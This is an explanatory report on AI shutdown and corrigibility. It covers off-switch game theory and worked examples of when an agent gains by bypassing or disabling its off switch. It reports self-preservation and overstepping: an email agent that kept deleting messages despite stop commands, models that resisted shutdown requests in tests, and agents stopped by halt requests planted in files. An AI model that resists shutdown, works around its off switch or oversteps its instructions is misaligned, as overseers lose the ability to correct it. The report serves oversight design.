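| Caution | E[*U* after shutdown] ≥ 0 | Shutting the agent down does no harm on average. |

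The "do" in the first row means that we treat the request as made, whatever the human would otherwise have chosen. An agent can therefore be obedient even if nobody ever tells it to stop.

Carey and Everitt prove that if an agent is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant, the human's expected utility is at least zero. The proof divides situations into cases by what the human can see. In cases where continuing is worse than shutting down, a vigilant human requests a shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good. The arrangement is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

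This proof fails at the human's step if the human doesn't issue a stop when one is needed. Suppose that an agent's actions are equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 and that the log shows which. If a vigilant engineer stops every bad action, the expected value per action is 5. If the engineer misses a share *m* of the bad actions, the expected value falls to 5 − 10*m*, which is negative once *m* exceeds one half, even though the agent obeys every command it receives.

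Vigilance in this sense depends on what the available information implies, so it differs from alertness. With the monitor that flags 95% of harmful sessions, only about five in every 990,000 unflagged sessions are harmful. An engineer who lets all 990,000 run is vigilant by this definition, although someone should have stopped the five harmful ones. The engineer could prevent that harm with better feedback, but not by being more diligent with the same feedback.

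An engineer can also fail to be vigilant while acting sensibly on their own beliefs, because the definition uses the agent's actual behaviour to calculate the expected outcome. For example, an engineer who should have stopped an instance but left it running was not vigilant, even if they mistakenly thought it would ask before deleting anything.

Unneeded stops never violate vigilance. An overseer who shuts down every run without reading a log still counts as vigilant, but the proof then guarantees only an outcome no worse than neutral, and that guarantee depends on the agent's caution. Carey and Everitt include caution because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, so that even a vigilant human would have to leave it on. An agent can also violate caution without aiming to avoid shutdown, for example by deleting old records before it has written the new copies.

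The requirement that the agent "ensures" vigilance seems to make the agent responsible for the overseer's mistakes, though it can help prevent only some of them. Carey and Everitt suggest training an agent to explain the consequences of its plans, or having AI advisers debate a plan's merits. But an agent cannot give an engineer the authority to order a shutdown, and a good explanation does not help someone who approves the plan without reading it. Carey and Everitt say an agent has their property only relative to a particular human and interaction, so the same agent could have it with one engineer but not with another.

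They also concede that vigilance with probability one is a strict requirement, and that researchers still have to find out how close to it is safe enough. They require it because of another theorem, which covers changes in the human's values or habits that leave vigilance intact. Only obedience together with vigilance guarantees that, whatever the change, the human will do at least as well as by shutting the agent down. If vigilance occasionally lapses, the human will in some circumstances be worse off for having failed to control the agent.

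Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down when it should without waiting for a request. Such an agent would need less supervision. It would still shut down when its overseer is asleep or overloaded, but only if it correctly judges what the human wants. An agent can meet this definition while manipulating the human and doing the opposite of what they ask, as long as it shuts down in the right cases.

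### When deferring to a fallible human pays

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent has a reason to leave its off switch enabled. The agent's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure whether a planned action would help. It can act at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off; or switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

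Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, and π(*U*) the probability that the human lets an action of that value go ahead. Acting at once is worth E[*U*], and waiting is worth E[π(*U*)*U*]. The agent's incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and the better of its two alternatives:

Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

A perfect human allows every good action and stops every bad one, so an agent that waits for the human's decision keeps all the gains and avoids all the losses. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

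Now suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4, and deferring to a perfect human is worth 8. If the human wrongly stops a fraction *f* of good actions and misses a fraction *m* of needed stops, deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *f*) − 0.2 × 20 × *m* = 8(1 − *f*) − 4*m*

Subtracting the 4 for acting gives deferring's advantage over acting as 4(1 − 2*f* − *m*), so deferring is better only when 2*f* + *m* is below 1.

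| Overseer | *f* | *m* | Value of deferring | Advantage over acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 0 | 8 | +4 |
| Misses half of the needed stops | 0 | 0.5 | 6 | +2 |
| Never stops anything | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrongly stops half of the good actions | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Decides by tossing a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −2 |
| Stops everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

If an overseer never stops anything, this agent gains nothing by deferring, because waiting leads to the same outcome as acting. Missed stops alone cannot make waiting worse than acting, but unneeded stops can, because they prevent good actions that the agent would otherwise have carried out.

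These figures assume that asking the overseer does not reduce the agent's payoff. If waiting for an answer reduces it by 1, asking is not worthwhile when the overseer misses more than three quarters of the needed stops, even if they never stop a good action. The testers in Anthropic's coding study approved about 86% of the clearly dangerous commands. With *m* at 0.86 and no penalty for waiting, deferring to them would be worthwhile only if they refused fewer than about 7% of harmless commands. Real payoffs would differ, but the calculation shows how little an agent may gain by deferring to an inattentive overseer.

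The general condition uses *p*, *L* and *C* from the overseer's own stopping rule. When acting is better than switching off, deferring pays if

*pL*(1 − *m*) > (1 − *p*)*Cf*

The agent has a reason to wait for the human only if the expected harm that the human prevents exceeds the expected value lost when the human stops good actions. If *p*, the agent's probability that its action is bad, falls from 20% to 1%, the expected harm falls from 4 to 0.2. The agent then has a reason to wait only if the human stops less than about 2% of good actions, even if the human never misses a bad one. As an agent becomes more confident that its actions are good, it has less reason to tolerate unneeded stops.

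Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent that is certain of an action's value has a reason to wait for a human's decision only if the human chooses perfectly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates their result as a balance between the agent's uncertainty and the human's irrationality. A designer would sometimes want the agent to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch.

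They also consider humans who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Such a human allows an action of utility *U* with probability π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With the payoffs above and β = 10, the human wrongly stops 27% of good actions and misses 12% of bad ones, and deferring has an advantage of about 1.4. With β = 20, these error rates rise to 38% and 27%, and the advantage becomes slightly negative even though the human still does much better than chance.

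The game models an ideally rational agent that knows how often its overseer errs. It does not predict that a present-day coding agent will calculate *f* and *m* and then disable its off switch, but it does show a weakness in any design where the agent's obedience depends on the overseer being useful. Under such a design, overseers who perform badly would lose control of the agent.

Making the agent less confident in its estimates only partly solves the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an overconfident agent is hard to correct, while an underconfident one is ineffective.

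### When the agent's goals contain an error

The off-switch game assumes that the agent is uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, drops that assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game, in which an agent learns what a human values from what the human does.)

In Carey's example, the agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half, and only the human knows which case applies. In 10% of agents, the programmers have made a sign error, so the agent scores the −50 outcome as +54.

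A faulty agent expects a payoff of either 2 or 54 from the risky action, and both are better than 1. Nothing it could learn from the human's order would change its choice, so it ignores both the advice to take the safe action and the later order to shut down. The sign error and the disaster coincide in 5% of cases, which contribute −2.5 to the average payoff. Even if every other case had the maximum payoff of 2, the average would be negative, however well the human chose their orders.

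Carey then makes the agent obey shutdown orders automatically, whatever it has calculated. The human advises the safe action and orders a shutdown if the agent does anything else. A working agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9. The improvement disappears if the agent can reach its goal by a route where the shutdown order does not apply, because a faulty agent prefers that route.

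Here the human gives the right command at the right time, so better training would not help. Carey concludes that the stop mechanism should depend on as little of the agent as possible. He proposes a small module, with code that engineers can verify, that monitors for the shutdown command and overrides everything else. The agent must also have no incentive to damage or avoid the module.

Carey's objection does not refute the off-switch theorems, which apply to agents with correct models of the human. He also thinks a system with such a module could fit within the same framework. He argues against relying on the theorems alone because people most need an off switch when something in the design has gone wrong, and the same fault may have removed the agent's reason to let them use it.

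### When each side knows something the other does not

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human knows the value of the agent's proposed action. In practice, the agent may have read thousands of files that the engineer has never opened. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent with information the human lacks may do better by bypassing the human, even if the human is perfectly rational.

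In their example, an agent has code for deleting files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The code is compatible with only 1.0 or only 2.0, also with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth zero.

| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
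|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, a user with version 1.0 refuses, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and a user with version 2.0 agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The best joint plan therefore has the agent bypass the user half of the time, even though the user has made no mistake.

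In this example, feedback telling the user which code the agent had would restore the user's role. The user could then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, it can leave the decision to the human without lowering the expected payoff.

The effects of partial improvements are less predictable. Garber and colleagues find cases in which, under the best plan, the agent defers less often when the human has more information or when the two can exchange a limited message. The human's expected outcome does not get worse in these cases, so the finding is not a reason to withhold logs from engineers. But a company that improves its dashboards should check separately whether its agent defers more often, rather than assume that it will.

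An agent might also get the information it needs without the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent could have a reason to disable its off switch, find out more, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that an agent's deference depends on both where it can get information and how well calibrated it is.

### Deference without trust

Some recent proposals would have the agent defer to the human whether or not it expects the human to choose well. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate scores that reward, in order of priority, deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The higher-priority scores are weighted heavily enough that no gain on the task can make up for bypassing the human.

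In the worked example, the value of the task ranges from −20 to +10, so bypassing the human gains at most 30. If the agent's score for waiting is 100 higher than its score for acting at once, it waits for every overseer in the table, including the one who stops everything.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. Such an agent might prefer one way of spending an hour to another, but it would not prefer running for an hour to running for ten minutes, so it would have no reason to give anything up to postpone a shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has a related requirement, that an agent's preferences about shutdown and about other acts do not depend on each other.

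These designs stop an overseer's mistakes from affecting the agent's motives, but not from affecting the outcome. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent. An agent can wait for permission every time and still do harm on average because the human keeps granting permission. Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt do, to show that his own design benefits the human.

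Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in the form of worse performance. In the worked example, an agent that must defer to the coin-tossing overseer earns 2 instead of 4, so the tax is half of what it could have earned.

That calculation relies on the agent's estimate of the risk. Suppose the agent estimates a 20% probability of harm when the true figure is 50%. Acting is then worth −5, and deferring to the coin-tosser is worth −2.5. The agent would calculate that deferring loses the human 2, when it in fact saves 2.5. Mandatory deference protects against such errors, and a company can reduce the value lost through deference by making its overseers more accurate.

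Training may also fail to produce such agents. Nayebi shows that small errors in the learned scores create only a small probability that the agent violates the safety rules, but someone still has to train scores that stay accurate in unfamiliar situations. *The Veto Variable* discusses Paul Christiano's more optimistic argument that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown may make corrigibility a stable outcome. It treats this as the strongest reply to its own more pessimistic view, which holds only if what the agent learns in such training fails to carry over to new situations.

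### Commands given without effect

A correct and timely command can still have no effect, either because it never arrives or because the agent does not respond to it.

Huang describes such a case. A researcher at Meta gave an agent named OpenClaw access to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. The agent began deleting messages in bulk. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but it continued until she ended the process by hand.

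The researcher was vigilant, but her repeated requests to stop had no effect. She had originally instructed the agent to propose actions and let her decide. This is the option called waiting in the off-switch game. According to Huang, the agent's memory system dropped that instruction, but Huang does not explain why the later stop commands failed. The agent may have read them and carried on, or it may not have processed new messages until it finished its current job. The case is therefore only weak evidence that the agent resisted, though it is good evidence that a stop message can fail.

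A message telling the agent to stop works only if the agent receives it, understands it and complies. Ending the process requires none of this. The researcher could end the process from her computer, but from her phone she could only send messages. If an agent deletes one email a second and its user needs three minutes to reach the computer, it deletes another 180 emails in that time. A button on the phone that ended the process would have reduced the delay, and giving the agent read-only access to her email would have made her instruction enforceable.

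Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. The most recent example is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), in which seven models together failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of shutdown requests, depending on the type of task. In some cases, the model had first confirmed that the request was genuine.

An agent that obeys every stop message creates the opposite problem, because people other than its overseers can stop it too. Biyani and colleagues hid requests to halt in files and query results that the agents read, and gave the agents no way to check who sent them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs, Grok 4.6 in 15 and Fable 5 in one. The samples are small, but they show that an obedient agent needs a way to tell who is giving the command. In the study's main tests, agents could check a digital signature on the request. A company that uses such signatures also has to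 ensure that the on-call engineer can sign a request at any hour.

A stop command can fail even when the agent complies, because work the agent started may continue. For this reason, Carey and Everitt separate the agent's decision to comply from the shutdown itself, *S*. If an agent hands a task to three others and only the original agent stops, *S* is not zero and the agent does not count as obedient, even if it replied "stopping now". Soares and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring a corrigible agent to create only corrigible agents, but that does not help with a scheduled payment job, which has no goals or judgement that could make it corrigible.

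An overseer can cut off an agent from outside without its cooperation, but doing so can cause harm. For example, Carey and Everitt note that it may be dangerous to directly switch off a system in charge of an electricity network. They suggest that a shutdown should ideally end the agent's influence on the world and return control to the user responsibly. Returning control responsibly usually requires the agent's help, as does letting it finish its current step before stopping. An overseer who asks for an orderly shutdown therefore needs a time limit, after which they use a command that works without the agent's help.

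### Who has to prevent which failure

In the table below, "agent" means that a corrigible agent would prevent the failure. "Overseer" means that preventing it depends on the people and the company around the agent, even if the agent is perfectly corrigible. "Both" means that neither side can prevent it alone.

| Failure | Who has to prevent it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives a stop command and carries on | Agent | Obedience rules this out. A stop that works without the agent is the backup. |
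| The agent hides evidence or misleads the overseer | Agent | Corrigibility forbids deception. |
| The agent disables its off switch or works around it | Agent | A corrigible agent preserves the means of stopping it. |
| The overseer sees the danger and does not order a stop | Overseer | Obedience has no effect until someone gives a command. |
| The overseer lacks the authority to stop the agent or would suffer for using it | Overseer | Only the company can change this. |
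| The overseer resumes the agent before anyone has removed the fault | Overseer | A corrigible agent accepts the command to resume. |
| The agent honestly reports something false | Overseer | Honesty does not correct a misunderstanding, so the overseer needs an independent source. |
| The overseer orders a harmful correction | Both | The agent can warn of the effect, but the overseer has to heed the warning. |
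| A stop interrupts a job at a bad moment | Both | The agent has to work in steps that are safe to interrupt, and the overseer has to choose between an orderly and an immediate stop. |
| Other agents or scheduled jobs continue after a shutdown | Both | The agent has to keep its work stoppable, and the overseer needs commands that reach all of it. |
| An outsider sends a false stop command | Both | The agent has to check the sender, and the company has to give its overseers a way to prove who they are. |

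## Writing requirements and testing the overseers

Overseers can stop even a perfectly corrigible agent too late or restart it too early. A company can reduce these errors by writing testable requirements for what people and equipment must do, and by testing the overseers as well as the agent.

An analyst can write a requirement by reversing an unsafe control action. Carlucci and colleagues do this with their hazards, and add "if-then" rules for what must happen if a hazard arises anyway. At the invented software company, "the engineer lets an instance run while it is deleting customer records" would become "the engineer must end any instance that is deleting customer records". But even the engineer who missed the deletions would agree with that requirement. To prevent the miss, a requirement must address its cause, so the analyst writes it after working out the loss scenarios.

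### Six requirements and their causes

| Requirement | Error it addresses | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| A named person can stop the agent at every hour, and a named deputy takes over if they do not answer. | Stop given too late | An alert arrives at night and nobody is responsible for it. |
| The company decides in advance which signs require a stop. | Stop not given, or given too late | The engineer waits for more evidence or fears blame. |
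| Any one overseer may order a stop, but two must agree to resume. | Stop given too late; agent resumed too early | Stops need approval, while one executive can restart the agent. |
| The agent's permission to operate expires unless a person renews it. | Stop not given | Nobody notices that anything is wrong. |
| A stop revokes credentials and cuts network access. | Stop has no effect | The agent ignores a message, or its scheduled jobs continue. |
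| Records outside the agent's reach confirm that activity has ceased. | Further stop commands not given | The screen reports a stop that did not happen. |

Keeping someone on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting holiday cover. Having the named person on call overnight costs less, but the response is slower. Whoever is on duty also needs the technical means to stop the agent. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* points out that when an agent comes inside another firm's software, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT gets to use the kill switch. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has advised organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Naming one person can make everyone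 else less watchful, which is a reason to let the others stop the agent too.

OpenAI has a trigger agreed in advance. After its most severe monitoring alerts, staff should pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, according to an opinion piece in Gulf News. An engineer following such a rule does not have to prove that there is danger, and managers can hardly blame them for a stop that the rule required. But the rule would cause many unneeded stops at the company in the earlier example, which had 101 alerts a day and an engineer with time to investigate 12. It would pause the other 89 sessions, nearly all of them harmless, so it should reserve the rule for types of alert that are accurate much more often. A fast agent could also do serious damage within the 30 minutes.

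Engineers may also treat a list of triggers as complete and ignore a danger that is not on it. One trigger that is easy to forget is a lack of reliable evidence about what the agent is doing. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military AI, proposes that the organisation should then reduce the agent's permissions in proportion to the risk.

Letting any one overseer order a stop causes more unnecessary stops, and requiring two people to resume may leave a service down overnight because one of them is asleep. If two people each overlook an unrepaired fault 20% of the time, requiring both signatures lowers the chance of missing it to 4% when they check independently, but leaves it at 20% when the second signs because the first has signed. The company can ask each person to check before seeing the other's answer and to record evidence that the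 fault is gone.

Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire for agents that nobody is watching closely, IT Brew reports. With a four-hour limit, ten instances running around the clock need 60 renewals a day. If a fault begins at a random moment and the engineer refuses the next renewal, the agent runs for another two hours on average. But if the engineer approves renewals as readily as Claude Code users approved commands, the limit achieves almost nothing, and a script that renews credentials automatically removes the limit altogether. Credentials may also expire halfway through a job, so the agent should not begin a step that it cannot finish in time.

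In interim advice published in August 2026, the NCSC recommended that controls for halting an agent also restrict its network access and interrupt its link to the model, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. It also recommended giving each agent its own identity. Separate identities take administrative work, but without them the safety team may revoke a key that a billing service also uses. Cutting network access can stop logs from leaving the machine, so that overseers cannot see what the agent did last.

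Eurasia Review illustrates the need for independent confirmation with a hypothetical logistics system. An operator suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments and the screen acknowledges the order, but a second agent keeps issuing changes through another service. The services' own records would reveal this, though the company has to pay to store and protect them. If the logging fails, an engineer might mistake an empty log for evidence that the agent has stopped. The engineer could test the logging by making a harmless change and checking that it appears in the log. Someone also has to read the schedule, because an hour without logged changes does not rule out a job scheduled for midnight.

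### When to leave the stop to a machine

An interlock blocks or halts something without waiting for a person. The company needs one wherever a loss can happen sooner than the worst-case stop latency, as with the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Eurasia Review argues that in such cases people should set the limits in advance and enforce them with mechanisms the AI cannot rewrite or bypass.

Even when a stop must be fast, it is suitable for automation only if the machine can detect the danger and a false alarm would be tolerable. It is easy to detect that an agent is deleting a record that has no copy, but hard to detect that it is pursuing the wrong goal. Refusing one deletion by mistake is usually tolerable, while shutting down the whole deployment by mistake may not be.

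Suppose the company installs an interlock that halts any instance that deletes more than 250 records in a minute. The agent that moves customer records in batches of 100 deletes 300 a minute in normal operation. The interlock would halt it on the third batch, after it deleted the old copies but before it wrote the new ones. Raising the limit to 1,000 would let this job run, but it would also let a faulty agent delete 900 records a minute, or 54,000 in an hour. A rule against deleting any record without a verified copy would separate these two cases, which no speed limit does, and it would also force the agent to write the new copies first.

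False alarms add up even when they are rare. Ten agent instances that each act every 20 seconds take 43,200 actions a day. An interlock that wrongly blocks one action in 10,000 would block about 4.3 a day, and if an engineer needed ten minutes to clear each one, that would take about 43 minutes a day.

With an interlock, people no longer give the stop command in these cases, but they can still make mistakes with the interlock itself.

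| Human command | How it can be unsafe |
|---|---|
| Set the limit | The engineer sets it above the rate at which a faulty agent does damage, or below the rate of normal work. |
| Change the limit | The engineer leaves it unchanged after the agent gets a new model or new duties. |
| Override the interlock | The engineer overrides it while the danger is real, or refuses to while it is blocking an urgent repair. |
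| Restore the interlock | The engineer leaves it switched off after the urgent job has finished. |

The last row again concerns resuming too early or too late. An override should therefore expire automatically, and the company should track how many are open and how old they are. Carlucci and colleagues recommend giving auditors the same figures for exceptions to an agent's permissions and isolation.

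Overseers may also check less because they trust the interlock, as the Therac-25 operator trusted her machine's safety mechanisms. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* reports a related disagreement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorses emergency switches under human control, while its co-founder Bill Gates calls a kill switch "not enough" and prefers continuous automated monitoring. Gates's proposal would help with fast losses only if the monitor could also block an action.

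### Drills with one agent and with many

In a stand-down drill, an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer access systems. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an agent should have no system access until it passes this drill, and that the drill must include agents working as a team. Its main evidence is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

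At the software company, testers could run ten instances on a copy of the production systems. They would give the instances a shared task, have one schedule a job for later, and have another hand part of its work to a third. Halfway through the task, the engineer would order a stop. The testers would measure how long after the order the last action appeared in the records, and keep watching until after the scheduled job was due.

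Groups are harder to stop than single agents. If each instance has a 99% chance of stopping in time, independently of the others, ten will all stop in about 90% of drills. Seven hundred, roughly the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face, would all stop in fewer than one drill in 1,000. The chance that all of them stop could be even lower if an instance that is still running can restart the others. It could be much higher if one command cuts off every instance, though a fault in that command would leave them all running.

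Eurasia Review warns that average response times can hide occasional delays beyond a critical deadline. If 19 drills take two minutes and one takes 62, the average is five minutes. That is well within a ten-minute deadline, even though one drill missed it. A company should therefore report the slowest time and the share of drills that missed the deadline.

A drill that everyone knows about in advance mainly tests execution. The engineer is at their desk, knows that a stop is needed and will not be blamed for ordering it. In the worked example with a stop latency of 60 minutes, an announced drill might measure only the five minutes it takes to revoke access. The drill is still worth doing first, because it can reveal a job that keeps running after the stop.

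Turner reports that the NCSC suggests starting experiments in office hours and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Daytime drills don't test how the controls work at four in the morning, so the company needs some night drills before it relies on the controls at night.

### Planted faults and what 54 out of 60 means

To test detection and judgement, testers can plant faults in ordinary shifts without warning. For example, an instance might start deleting records from a dummy database that looks live on the engineer's screen. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into pictures of real bags. The testers record when the fault began, when the alert appeared, when an overseer opened it, when the overseer ordered the stop and when the agent last acted, so that they can tell which step was slow.

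Suppose that the engineers stop 54 of 60 planted faults in time. The observed rate is 90%, but another 60 faults might give a different result. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a rate *r* observed in *n* trials, uses *z* = 1.96:

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *r* = 0.9 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 80% to 95%, so the engineers may be missing between 5% and 20% of faults. Narrowing the interval to about three percentage points on either side would take about 380 planted faults.

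Small changes between tests are also weak evidence of a real change. If the engineers stopped 48 of 60 faults in the previous quarter, their rate has risen from 80% to 90%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of about 3 points to a rise of about 23, so the company cannot yet tell whether its new procedure helped.

The engineers can also have a serious weakness that the overall rate doesn't show. Suppose 40 of the faults came during the day and 20 at night, and all six misses were at night. The engineers then stopped every daytime fault but only 70% of those at night (with an interval of about 48% to 85%). If one engineer missed all six faults, the 60 trials are not independent, and the overall interval of 80% to 95% is too narrow.

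An engineer who stopped every run would score 60 out of 60, so testers also need to plant unusual but harmless runs and count how many the engineers stop. Even then, the result may overstate how well the engineers would do in normal work. Planting faults makes them more common than usual, and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. The planted faults may also be more obvious than real ones, because testers can stage only faults they have thought of.

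Regularly planting faults can keep engineers alert, but it also gives them a new excuse to ignore an alarm, because it might be a test. The company can require them to respond to every fault as if it were real, and wait until the response has ended to reveal whether the fault was planted.

The same technique works for resumption. After a staged stop, the testers present a repair that does not work to the two people who must agree to a restart, and record whether they let the agent resume on a test copy. If they reject all of 20 such repairs, they could still accept up to about 15% of bad repairs under the 3/*n* bound.

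A company that tests its own overseers has an incentive to make the tests easy. Outside auditors may have a similar incentive. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California is considering having officials assign the auditors, which would reduce that pressure. Publishing the full results could help attackers, for example by revealing how slowly a company responds at night. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose giving a designated auditor the full operational data and publishing only aggregated or redacted figures.

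### What laws and guidance cover

Most political attention goes to whether AI systems have a stop mechanism. Besides the measures below, a Senate bill announced in September 2026 proposes an "emergency button". Oregon's governor has told officials to consider a "kill switch" for certain systems the state buys, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is already law, but its duties do not apply yet. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that a person can halt them "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. That wording covers harmful interruptions as well as missing stops. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which the Act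 calls automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since students in Skitka's experiment who learned about these errors still missed as many unannounced events as other students.

Article 14 sets no time limit for a stop and no condition for a restart. Its two-person rule applies to most uses of remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

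The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop their systems, cut off users and suspend individual accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a serious incident "has occurred", and would have to verify that the company had obeyed. These provisions address cases where a company refuses to stop its system or where the stop has no effect. When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and measures such as switching to a backup system.

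The bill does less to prevent late stops. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and an order could come only after an incident. Incidents in structured testing do not count, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill also sets no condition for lifting an order other than an appeal. A company would have 48 hours to appeal and the Secretary would have five days to answer, so a mistaken order could stand for a week before its first review.

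On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before new members take office on 3 January. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, will then be in the House leadership and could reintroduce it. Lawmakers also disagree about who should control the switch. FOX 13 Seattle quotes Senator John Kennedy, who wants companies rather than any government to do so.

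California's executive order of 18 September asked for recommendations rather than requiring companies to install a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains. The state published these nonbinding recommendations in November. If enacted, they would require large developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. They would also let the state order a stop on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, without waiting for damage to occur. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation from January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

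The NCSC's advice comes closest to what the invented software company needs, because it is for organisations that run agents as well as those that develop models. It recommends making named people responsible, monitoring in near real time and being able to "pull the plug" immediately. The advice is voluntary, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

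| | Stop not given | Stop does harm | Stop comes too late | Agent resumed too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to interrupt; awareness of automation bias | Halt in a safe state | No time limit | No condition |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Government order, with verification | Disruption and backup systems considered | Order only after an incident | No condition |
| California's recommendations | State order; proof that a shutdown works | Least restrictive measure | Order possible before harm occurs | Order lifted once imminent danger has passed |
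| NCSC interim advice | Named responsibility; live monitoring | No specific measure reported | Immediate halt | No condition reported |

The NCSC and California do the most to address late stops, but neither is reported to set a maximum time from the first harmful action to the last. An agent that acts every 20 seconds could still take 8,640 actions within California's 48-hour reporting deadline. A government order can be a backup when a company refuses to act, but the company's own staff or an interlock will have to make most stops.

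Only California's proposal sets a condition for resumption. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would rescind an order once the imminent danger had passed. This protects companies from a stop that lasts too long, but it may not prevent an early restart. Switching off a model can end the imminent danger while leaving the fault in place, as happened with the Therac-25 in Tyler. The state's emergency services office would investigate after each order. Legislators could close this gap by barring a restart until the investigation has found the fault and someone has tested the repair.
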